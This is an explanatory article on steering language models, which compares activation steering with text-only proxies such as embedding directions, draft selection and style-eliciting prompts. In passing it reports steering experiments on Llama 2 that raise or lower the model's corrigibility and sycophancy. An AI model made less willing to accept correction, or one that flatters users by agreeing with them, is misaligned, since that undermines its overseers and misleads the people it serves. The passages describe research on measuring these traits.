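# Steering language models without access to their internal activations: text-only proxies and how faithful they are

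## What is activation steering, and what is left when only text can be exchanged?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes to produce each word. For example, instead of asking for more formal prose in the prompt, a user can derive a list of numbers associated with formal writing, called a *steering vector*, and add it to the model's internal calculations while it generates text. This requires a copy of the model that the user can open and modify. Users of closed commercial models can only send text to a company's server and receive text back. A *text-only proxy* tries to get the effect of activation steering under that restriction, using prompts, outputs and sometimes a second model that turns texts into vectors. Whether a proxy is faithful depends on what it is compared with, which could be the steered model's internal state, its outputs,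 or the style the user originally wanted.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of these steps:

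$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \pi(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's estimate for the next token and $L$ is the length of the response. Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, so a small early shift in $\pi$ can lead to a quite different reply.

A language model turns incoming tokens into probabilities for the next token by passing them through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). The model first assigns each token a starting vector. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from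 one token's vector to another's. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into scores for the next token.

An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token, so a 200-token passage in a 32-layer model has 6,400 of them. Each contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering relies on this, because a vector that someone adds at layer 13 reaches all the later layers just as layer 13's own output does.

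### Building a steering vector

Suppose the aim is formality. The user collects one set of formal texts and one set of casual texts, ideally in pairs with the same content, and runs them all through the model. For each text the user records the activation $h$ at one chosen layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the average over the formal set minus the average over the casual set, the *difference of means*:

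$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{-}$$

In a made-up example, each activation has only two numbers. Two formal texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1). Two casual texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal average gives $v$ = (3, 0). The second number varies between the casual texts, but it cancels out because its average is the same for both styles.

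During generation, the user replaces each activation $h$ at the same layer with $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. With $\alpha$ = 2, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (8, 5), and the remaining layers use the new value. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the output towards casual writing.

Im and Li give a reason for using the average. Suppose the same vector $v$ is added to the activation $h^{-}$ of every negative example to bring it close to the activation $h^{+}$ of its positive partner. The average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2$, is smallest when $v$ is the mean of $h^{+} - h^{-}$, which for paired examples equals the difference of means. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model mostly agree with this theorem. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts changes to itself), steering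 with the difference of means gave the target answer an average probability of 86%, compared with 79% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation.

However, the theorem is about distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that the text will be formal. The result also depends on the examples. If the formal texts happen to be longer, $v$ will encode length as well as formality.

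Two papers from 2023 gave the method its familiar forms. In one of them, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, padding the prompts to the same number of tokens, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the resulting vector to the activations at a chosen position in a new prompt. Without steering, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test, they built a vector for weddings and tried it at each layer of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose activations have 1,600 numbers. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained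 a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. Counting these words measures whether completions mention the topic, but not whether their sentences make sense.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, thought a single pair was too noisy to work reliably across behaviours and prompts, so Contrastive Activation Addition averages over hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, one with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and one with the other letter, so the two texts differ by one token. They recorded the activations at that letter, averaged the differences and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the vector for corrigibility raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from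 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. On the same test, steering worked poorly for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The score fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when the vector was supposed to increase it.

Panickssery and colleagues also steered free-form answers and had GPT-4 rate them. This was an early use of a *model judge*, a language model that scores outputs for a trait or for quality. Both GPT-4 and human readers found the text worse at large steering strengths, so the team restricted the range. The need for *coherence*, meaning that steered text remains fluent, relevant and sensible, limits $\alpha$ in practice.

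### Levels of access

Both methods require reading and modifying activations. Customers of closed models get much less access, and how much they get varies by provider and model.

With *text-only access*, a user can send prompts and read outputs. The user can give instructions, include worked examples in the prompt, generate several drafts and keep the best, or ask the model to rewrite a draft. To learn how often the model does something, the user has to sample many replies and count. The word "steering" is also used for sending text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes mid-turn steering, which lets users send further written instructions while the model is still working and doesn't involve a vector.

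The next level of access adds token probabilities to the text. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Google's Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI. The user receives scores for each chosen token and its leading alternatives, and so could see whether an instruction makes "Yours sincerely" more likely than "Cheers" without generating hundreds of letters. These scores come from the end of the computation, and the user still can't see the activations that led to them.

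This level of access is becoming less available in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September, GPT-6 Astra does not support token probabilities. The company's GPT-6 guide says developers should not request them when using reasoning, and reasoning cannot be switched off in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. That leaves GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in non-reasoning mode. For Google, the evidence comes from customers. One, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quoted an error message saying that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews do not support the feature, which had worked until that day. Another, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could still get token probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A method that depends on them may therefore fail on a newer model even if it worked on the previous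 one.

A separate embedding service gives the user vectors for texts, including texts the steered model has written. It gives no further access to the steered model, so a method that uses one still counts as text-only. Such services are easy to get. Google sells one. A correction in the forum post *Deprecation notice* says OpenAI is keeping its model text-embedding-3-small. Anthropic's *Embeddings* page says the company has no embedding model of its own and points customers to Voyage AI.

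Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine all its computations. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains the model further on them. A firm could train a model on formal replies, for example, instead of asking for formality in every prompt. But the provider keeps the weights, and the customer still sees only text. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

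Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives them full access to its activations. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, loaded Llama 2 with standard software and modified the code to save activations and add vectors to them. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide describes no comparable control.

### Why an embedding cannot serve as a steering vector

Below, *embedding* always means a vector that a separate model assigns to a whole text, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. Embeddings are easily confused with activations, which are also long lists of numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that many people call the vectors in the residual stream "embeddings", and Im and Li do so throughout their paper.

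Subtracting the average embedding of casual texts from that of formal texts gives an *embedding direction*, by the same difference-of-means formula as a steering vector. A closed model offers no place to insert this direction, and it would not work as a steering vector even if there were one. An embedding summarises a finished text in one vector, while the steered model has a different activation for each token at each layer. The numbers also mean different things, because the meaning of each position in a vector depends on how the particular model was trained. Google's *Embeddings* page covers two embedding models from the same company, both of which return 3,072 numbers by default, and warns that vectors from one are incompatible with vectors from the other. Adding an embedding to the activations of an unrelated model, even one of matching size, would push that model in an arbitrary direction.

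An embedding direction can still help the user choose or score texts without access to the model's activations. To steer the model, the user then has to change the prompt or select among the model's outputs.

### Three senses of fidelity

A user might want a formal letter declining an invitation. The reference is an open model with a formality vector added at some strength. The proxy is the same model without the vector, given a written instruction to be formal. Three comparisons are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions.

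*State fidelity* is how closely the proxy reproduces the activations that the steering vector produces. Testing it requires recording and comparing the activations from both runs, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the proxy's outputs match those of the activation-steered model. *Intent fidelity* is how closely the outputs match what the user wanted. Testing it doesn't require an activation-steered model, only some way to judge whether the letters are formal.

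If the steering strength is too high, the steered model might write in stiff, repetitive legal phrases while the instruction produces an ordinary courteous refusal. The proxy then has good intent fidelity but poor behavioural fidelity, and it serves the user better than the steered model does. If the formal examples were all long, the vector might mainly make letters longer. A proxy tuned to imitate the steered model will then also write long, chatty letters, so it has high behavioural fidelity but doesn't give the user the formal letters they wanted.

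A proxy might also write letters that readers can't tell from the steered ones, even though its activations are quite different. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. Adding $v$ at a small strength $\alpha$ changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores change with each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then adding $v + v_0$ produces about the same scores as adding $v$ alone, but a different activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large models usually have many such directions.

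They also tested the idea on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. From the same 50 pairs of prompts, they derived two formality vectors, one by difference of means and one by principal component analysis. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.20 on Llama and 0.14 on Qwen (1 would mean the same direction). Yet a classifier gave similar formality scores to the texts produced with each vector. The scores differed by 0.23 standard deviations on Llama and 0.14 on Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath count a difference below 0.2 as negligible, so only the Qwen difference qualifies.

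Similar scores on one trait are weaker evidence than similar texts, and they could also occur if neither vector had much effect. This second concern is strongest for sentiment on Llama, where two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) gave nearly equal scores. The mathematical argument does not depend on these measurements, and it is enough to show that matching outputs do not imply matching activations. The experiment did not test how close a written prompt comes to a steering vector's activations, because both interventions were vectors.

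## What can averaged embedding differences do in place of a steering vector?

For a user who wants formal letters, the embedding direction is the average embedding of some formal texts minus the average embedding of some casual ones:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i^{+}) \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E(x_j^{-})$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedding of text $x$, the $x_i^{+}$ are the formal texts and the $x_j^{-}$ are the casual ones. The formula doesn't involve the model that will write the letters, but the user can embed any text that model produces and use $d$ to measure how far it lies in the formal direction.

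### Scoring a text

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embeddings of the formal texts average (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and those of the casual texts average (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $d$ = (0.4, −0.1, 0). The third number is the same in both averages, so the third number in $d$ is 0.

To score a new text, the user projects its embedding onto $d$:

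$$s(x) = \frac{E(x)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Dividing by the length of $d$, here about 0.41, turns $d$ into a unit direction, so the score doesn't depend on how far apart the two averages were. A candidate letter at (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.46, and another at (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.19. These scores need reference points because zero doesn't mean a neutral style. The formal average scores 0.53 and the casual average 0.12, so the first candidate scores close to typical formal writing and the second close to typical casual writing.

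*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to rate how positive or negative sentences are in English and Danish literature, including 19th-century hymns and Sylvia Plath's poetry. It builds the direction from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences. On the remaining sentences, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.60 for the best existing tool tested. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.63.

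In a follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), the same group built a direction on one collection of texts and applied it to another, and the correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.67. Other traits were harder, with a correlation of only 0.36 for the emotional intensity of sentences in a mixed collection of letters, blogs and news, although the human raters also agreed much less about intensity there. The follow-up also found that neutral sentences lie to one side of the straight line between negative and positive ones, so the three groups form a bend. If formality behaves the same way, a draft that scores halfway between casual and formal may not read as halfway between them.

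A single score can also hide variation within a long text. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) projects people's written answers onto a depression axis in three ways: by embedding the whole answer, by averaging over its sentences, and by taking its most extreme sentence. For a formal letter with one flippant line, sentence scores would probably be more useful than a score for the whole text.

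### Choosing among drafts

The simplest way to steer with $d$ is to ask the closed model for the same letter 16 times, embed all 16 drafts and keep the one with the highest score. To avoid the stiffest drafts, the user could instead keep the draft closest to a target score, say 0.40. Choosing a target score is the nearest equivalent to setting a steering strength, but it only affects which finished draft the user keeps, whereas steering strength affects what the model computes at every token.

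Choosing one of $n$ drafts can make a particular text at most $n$ times as likely, because the text first has to appear among the drafts. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, about 2% of unsteered completions mentioned weddings. At that rate, a user would need about 114 completions for a 90% chance that at least one mentions a wedding. For something that appears in one draft out of a thousand, they would need about 2,300. But selection avoids the incoherence that a large steering strength can cause, because every draft is an ordinary output.

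If the aim is a general trait such as formality, a handful of drafts may well include a good one, but a particular person's style is harder to match. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used an open model, Qwen 3 32B, to write 1,000 posts for 50 bloggers, with three ways of prompting for the blogger's style and one control that supplied only the content. It measured style with LUAR, an embedding model trained to recognise authors. Real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers 0.626. All four sets of generated posts scored below 0.626, so they resembled the target blogger's writing less than another blogger's posts did.

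*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found a similar gap for reviews. When GPT 5.2 imitated particular people's reviews, its versions were mostly in a different region of the embedding space from the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the originals. Neither experiment generated hundreds of drafts and kept the best, so both could have missed a rare good imitation. But if typical drafts are this far from the target, picking the best of 16 is unlikely to close the gap.

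### Checking rewrites and choosing examples

A user can also ask for a rewrite and use $d$ to check whether it moved in the right direction. Suppose rewriting the casual candidate moves its embedding from (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Its score rises by 0.27, from 0.19 to 0.46. But the embedding moved by 0.41 in total, so by Pythagoras it moved 0.31 at right angles to $d$, which is more than it moved towards formality. Some of that sideways change may be content that the rewrite dropped or invented, so the user should compare the two letters before accepting the new one.

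A text can also move towards a target style without reaching it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like themselves. It compared LUAR embeddings before and after editing, using similarity to reference texts instead of a direction. Editing increased similarity to the person's own unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations and reduced similarity to model-written text by 0.41. The drafts also moved more towards the editor's own style than towards other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the text sound generally human.

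Yet the edited drafts were still much closer to model-written text than to the person's own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. Checking only the direction of change would have missed this. The participants thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did, so it is unclear whether the remaining distance mattered for what they wanted.

The third use is choosing examples for a prompt. A user with a folder of old letters can score them all with $d$ and paste the three most formal into the prompt. This can get around the limit on selection, because examples in the prompt change the probability of every token that follows. The effect depends on how the model responds to the examples, since $d$ is only used to rank the letters. Turning $d$ itself into a written instruction requires another method, which the next section covers.

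### When the topic leaks into the direction

All three uses can go wrong if the formal and casual examples differ in something besides style. Suppose the formal texts are all about law, and the third number in the embedding is high for legal subjects. The formal average becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), the casual average stays at (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and $d$ becomes (0.4, −0.1, 0.4), which points towards law as much as towards formality. A casual text about law at (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) then scores 0.71, while the formal candidate from before scores 0.54, so the user would keep the casual text and discard the formal one.

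Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. Lyngbaek and colleagues assume that everything except sentiment is random noise that cancels out when many sentences are averaged. But a topic that all the formal texts share wouldn't cancel out, and a thousand more legal texts would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

Embeddings are especially prone to this because developers usually train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu et al., 2024) reports a test in which an embedding model has to match a sentence to one of two others, one with the same style but different content and one with the same content but a different style. On formality, roberta-base, a general-purpose text encoder, chose the style match 9% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. LUAR did so 14% of the time. When the content was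 the same throughout and only style could distinguish the sentences, roberta-base got 83% right. Its embeddings therefore contain information about formality, but differences in content outweigh it.

That result is encouraging for choosing among drafts, since 16 answers to one prompt mostly share their content, but less encouraging for choosing examples from a folder of letters on many subjects.

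One remedy is to change the embedding model. A *style representation* is an embedding trained to capture how a text is written more than what it says. Many developers train such models to recognise which texts have the same author, but Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that an author often returns to the same subjects, so the model can learn topic instead of style. They reduced the problem by using conversation labels to control for content during training. To control content more closely, Patel and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active and passive voice. Their model, StyleDistance, chose the style match 72% of the time on formality. Averaged over five features, including contractions and emoji, it did so only 29% of the time, so even this specialised model usually chose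 the content match.

The other remedy is to change the examples. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much this matters by training a classifier to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. They varied how many passages the two sets of training texts had in common, and defined the overlap as

$$1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. At an overlap of 0, the passage gives the translation away. At 1, it gives no clue.

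A classifier trained on translations with no passages in common scored 94.9% on new texts with the same imbalance, but only 55.3%, little better than guessing, when both translations covered the same passages. One trained with 60% overlap still scored 82% on that second test, and one trained on shared passages scored between 86% and 89% on every test. These figures come from a trained classifier, so they don't measure how much accuracy an averaged direction would lose. But they show that a good score on held-out texts proves little if those texts have the same imbalance as the examples.

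### Pairing each text with a neutral version

Parallel translations are rare outside the Bible, but a language model can write the missing half of each pair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, do this in a method called StyleVector. To capture how a journalist writes headlines, for example, they take each article $x_i$ with the journalist's headline $y_i$, and ask a general model to write its own headline $\hat{y}_i$ for the same article. They then run both versions through Llama 2 and average the differences between the activations $h$ at the last token:

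$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\,\right]$$

Both headlines describe the same article, so subtracting their embeddings should cancel out most of the subject matter. The general model can be closed, and the main experiments used GPT-3.5.

A user with text-only access can borrow the pairing and replace the activations with embeddings:

$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,E(y_i) - E(\hat{y}_i)\,\right]$$

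In the running example, the formal legal texts still average (0.6, 0.2, 0.8). Suppose their neutral versions, also about law, average (0.3, 0.3, 0.8). The difference is (0.3, −0.1, 0), so the legal component cancels out. The table shows how the two competing texts score on each direction.

| Direction | Formal candidate (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | Casual text about law (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0.46 | 0.12 |
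| Formal examples all about law | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Legal examples paired with neutral versions | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The cancellation depends on how closely the content of each pair matches. Two headlines for one article may emphasise different facts, and two long posts written from the same one-line summary may have little in common. Asking the model to paraphrase the original keeps the content closer, but the paraphrase may retain some of the original style. The writing prompt can also carry over style. In the blogger experiment, using the opening sentence of a real post as the prompt instead of a neutral summary inflated the baseline scores by 28 percentage points.

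A model's "neutral" prose also has a style. Baumler and colleagues found that model-written drafts were more alike than texts people wrote unaided. A direction built from human texts and model-written counterparts will therefore point partly away from the model's habits, and a high score may reflect how little a text sounds like a chatbot as well as how formal it is. For a contrast such as formal against casual, the user could ask one model to write both versions, so that its habits appear in both.

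Zhang and colleagues then use their vector for ordinary activation steering of Llama 2, which a customer of a closed model can't do. They score the output by its word overlap with what the person actually wrote. On titles for scholarly papers, this score rose from 0.109 without personalisation to 0.137, while on abstracts it hardly changed (0.2056 to 0.2060). They did not use embeddings from a separate model to choose drafts or examples, so their scores are not evidence that the embedding proxy works. The same applies to *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), which also subtracts model-written answers but averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer.

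One case study by Zhang and colleagues bears on choosing examples. For a new article about keeping teenagers safe online, they ranked one user's old headlines by closeness to the style vector, and separately by relevance according to Contriever, an embedding model for text search. "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process" ranked first for style and 16th for relevance, while "Internet Predators: Parents, Monitor Your Children!" ranked first for relevance and eighth for style. A user who picks examples by ordinary embedding similarity will tend to get the right subject but may miss the stylistic habit, in this case a colon followed by "Tips for". The style ranking used Llama's activations, so it is unclear whether $d_{\text{paired}}$ would have found the same headlines.

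### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

Subtracting vectors to isolate a meaning is older than activation steering. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that differences between word vectors capture relations between words. In the best-known example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers still use averaged word vectors to build scales. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) averages the vectors of words chosen to represent each end of a scale, subtracts one average from the other, and projects the average word vector of a person's posts onto the difference. This is the score from the start of the section, computed from vectors of words instead of whole texts.

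The step from measuring text to changing it needs a generator that can use the vector. Riley, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *TextSETTR*, trained one. Part of their model turns a sentence into a style vector of 1,024 numbers, and another part learns to repair a damaged sentence with the help of the style vector of the sentence before it. To make an informal sentence formal, they compute

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_x + \lambda\,(v_{\text{formal}} - v_{\text{informal}})$$

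where $v_x$ is the sentence's own style vector, the other two are averages over up to 100 examples each, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With 100 examples of each kind, a classifier judged that the model had reversed the sentiment of 73.7% of product-review sentences. In a version that allowed fewer word changes, the rate was 54.0%, and it fell to 25.3% when the researchers replaced $v_x$ with the target average instead of adding the difference. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that topic may enter the style vector too, because neighbouring sentences share it.

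Here a difference of averaged text vectors steers the output, but only because the researchers trained the generator to use those vectors. In a similar case with image generators, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) builds directions from contrasting pairs of texts and shifts the text embeddings that guide the picture.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the arithmetic to the activations of an ordinary language model. For each sentence, they searched for a vector that made an unmodified GPT-2 produce that sentence when added to its activations. They averaged these vectors separately over 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference at a strength of 2 turned "the taste is excellent!"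 into "the taste is unpleasant.", although at 1.5 the model kept repeating the word "bitter". The search requires full access to the model because it adjusts each vector by backpropagating errors through the model.

Finding such vectors was also slow, taking Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) 150 hours for one dataset in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. Recording activations instead took at most eight hours per dataset, and they could then subtract the average activation for all other styles from the average for the wanted style. This difference is the activation counterpart of $d$.

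*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) steers a model by transforming its output embeddings, the vectors, one per token, that the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. This requires access to the weights, although the title might suggest that embeddings can steer a model from outside.

### Why the direction may have no counterpart inside the model

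Suppose someone found a way to translate between the two spaces, a matrix $M$ such that $E(x) \approx M h(x)$ for every text $x$, where $h(x)$ is the writing model's activation at the end of the text. Then

$$d \cdot E(x) \approx (M^{\top} d) \cdot h(x)$$

and $M^{\top} d$ would be a direction in the model's own activations along which formal texts score high. Estimating $M$ would require activations, so this is no help with a closed model. More importantly, a direction that detects formality need not produce it. The embedding model reads a finished text and may respond to long words or missing contractions. The writing model has to compute something that leads to those choices before the words exist, and adding the detecting direction to its activations might have little effect. Konen and colleagues kept the two questions apart for the same reason. They first showed that activations can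 reveal a text's sentiment almost perfectly, and then tested separately whether the vectors changed what the model wrote.

Research on whether different models organise concepts alike gives mixed support for such a translation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found a centred kernel alignment above 0.7 (the maximum is 1) for most pairs of models it compared, including models from different companies. This measure is high when concepts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rotating one model's whole space doesn't change it, so formality can point in different directions in two models that score highly. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which groups activations into clusters and compares the clusters, found strong agreement between Qwen models of different sizes but weak agreement across model families. Neither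 paper tests how well a language model matches a separate embedding model.

Even within one system, two successful directions for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular. The image-steering paper compared its directions for "smile" and "anime" with those from another method and found cosine similarities close to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath's nearly perpendicular formality vectors are another example. So even if $d$ had an exact counterpart inside the writing model, there would be no single correct steering vector for it to match.

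A user who selects among drafts adds nothing to the model, so the activations behind the chosen draft are those of the unsteered model. Selection is therefore not an attempt to match a steered model's internal states, and it can be justified only by the text it delivers.

It is an open question whether that text resembles the output of a steered model. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have built an embedding direction and a steering vector from the same examples and compared the resulting texts. The evidence for $d$ comes mainly from scoring sentences that people had already written. It shows that $d$ can detect some traits, but not that selecting drafts with $d$ produces good letters. The comparison would be straightforward with an open model. Researchers could derive both vectors from the same paired texts, steer the model with the steering vector, and use $d$ to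 select among unsteered drafts. Readers, or an embedding model not used in the selection, could then judge the results.

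## How can a style vector be turned into a written prompt?

An embedding-based style vector can be used to rank drafts and check rewrites, but it can't be given to a closed model, which accepts only text. Translating the vector into words is useful when the user has examples of a style but no good description of it; a user who just wants formal letters can ask for them. For example, a firm's old letters might share a dozen habits of sentence length, punctuation and tone that nobody at the firm could list. A vector computed from the letters may capture those habits, and the task is then to find written instructions that lead a model to reproduce them.

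Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a decoder that turns the style representation of one text into a sentence listing up to ten features, for example "The author uses poetic descriptive style, uses anaphora in sentence beginnings." (Anaphora means repeating the same words at the start of successive sentences.) A user can paste that sentence into the prompt of any model, open or closed.

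### Why the decoder learns from known prompts

Ideally, training would adjust the decoder $D$ until its prompts produce text in the target style. Let $S(x)$ be the style representation of a target text $x$, and let $y$ be a new text that a language model writes when given the prompt $D(S(x))$. The aim is to make this distance small:

$$\lVert S(x) - S(y) \rVert$$

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a prompt can only change by whole words. Testing each candidate prompt also means generating a text and embedding it. Kim and Jurgens considered searching through prompts this way infeasible because there are so many possible ones.

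They worked backwards instead. They started with a prompt $s$, had a language model write a text $x$ that follows it, and trained the decoder to produce $s$ from $S(x)$. The training loss is the usual one for language models, which is low when the decoder gives each token of the true prompt a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_D\big(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, S(x)\big)$$

If the decoder recovers $s$ exactly, then $x$ and $y$ come from the same prompt and should have similar style representations. Recovering $s$ is an imperfect substitute for matching style, because the loss penalises the decoder for writing a different prompt even when that prompt produces the same style.

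Kim and Jurgens used training prompts that had already produced texts, so the prompts were known to work as instructions. The alternative was to have a model describe existing texts and use the descriptions as prompts, but descriptions can miss features or invent them.

To get a wide range of prompts, they had GPT-4o expand 12 categories of style to 26, including tone, punctuation and readability, and propose 40 features for each. They then removed near-duplicates by hand, which left 1,010 features, such as "Use all caps for emphasis" and "Sound friendly and open". Each training prompt combines between one and ten features from different categories. They paired each of 300,000 questions from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Yahoo Answers with two prompts. Three open models, each with about 14 billion parameters, wrote 1.8 million answers.

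The style vector comes from a 12-billion-parameter model that Kim and Jurgens trained to recognise authors. A small three-layer network converts it into 20 vectors like those a language model uses for tokens. Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter open model, receives these 20 vectors along with a written instruction to describe the style, and writes the prompt. Training changes only the small network, which learns to produce vectors that lead Ministral to write the right words. This took 16 hours on two graphics processors.

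### Recovering the original prompt

Kim and Jurgens first tested whether the decoder could recover the prompts behind 180,000 answers it had not trained on. They compared each decoded prompt with the true one by word overlap, sentence-embedding similarity and a model judge's rating. As baselines, they showed Ministral the answer and asked it to describe the style, using three different requests, and they also drew random prompts from the distribution used to build the dataset. The decoder did best on all three measures, with reported improvements of 76.0% in word overlap, 21.7% in embedding similarity and 42.8% in the judge's rating.

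All three kinds of description matched the true prompt less well than a random prompt did. Kim and Jurgens connect this to earlier findings that a model that can produce B from A often can't work out A from B. But the random prompts also had an advantage, because they came from the same list of 1,010 features as the true prompts. For two of the descriptions, Ministral was asked for a list of adjectives, which is unlikely to match an instruction about commas even if every adjective is accurate. For the third, it was asked for the same sentence format as the true prompts, but it wasn't given the list of features.

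The result therefore shows that the descriptions are poor guesses at the original instruction, though they may still be right about the style. Kim and Jurgens didn't use the descriptions as prompts for new text, so a user who asks a closed model to describe some letters and then follow its own description may get better results than this test suggests. The decoder's lead over the random prompts is more informative, because both use the same vocabulary but only the decoder received any information about the text.

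### Writing in the decoded style

The next two tests are closer to what a user wants. Kim and Jurgens gave Ministral each decoded prompt with a new question and measured how far the answer's style representation was from that of the original text. The original text was a model-written answer in one test and one of 60,000 human answers in the other. The human answers averaged 80 words and had no true prompt to recover.

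They compared the decoder with four Ministral prompts, each containing the original text and an instruction to imitate its style. They also tested TinyStyler (Horvitz et al., 2024), a small model that rewrites a text to match a style representation. TinyStyler uses the vector directly, so no one has to translate it into words. A user could run it on drafts from a closed model.

The table gives the distances, where a lower number means a closer match. Each style representation has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The imitation column shows the best result from the four prompts in each row.

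| Original text | Style representation used to measure | Decoded prompt | Best imitation prompt | TinyStyler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Kim and Jurgens's own | 26.07 | 35.39 | 49.97 |
| Model-written | LUAR | 6.01 | 8.26 | 11.40 |
| Model-written | StyleDistance | 6.82 | 8.24 | 10.82 |
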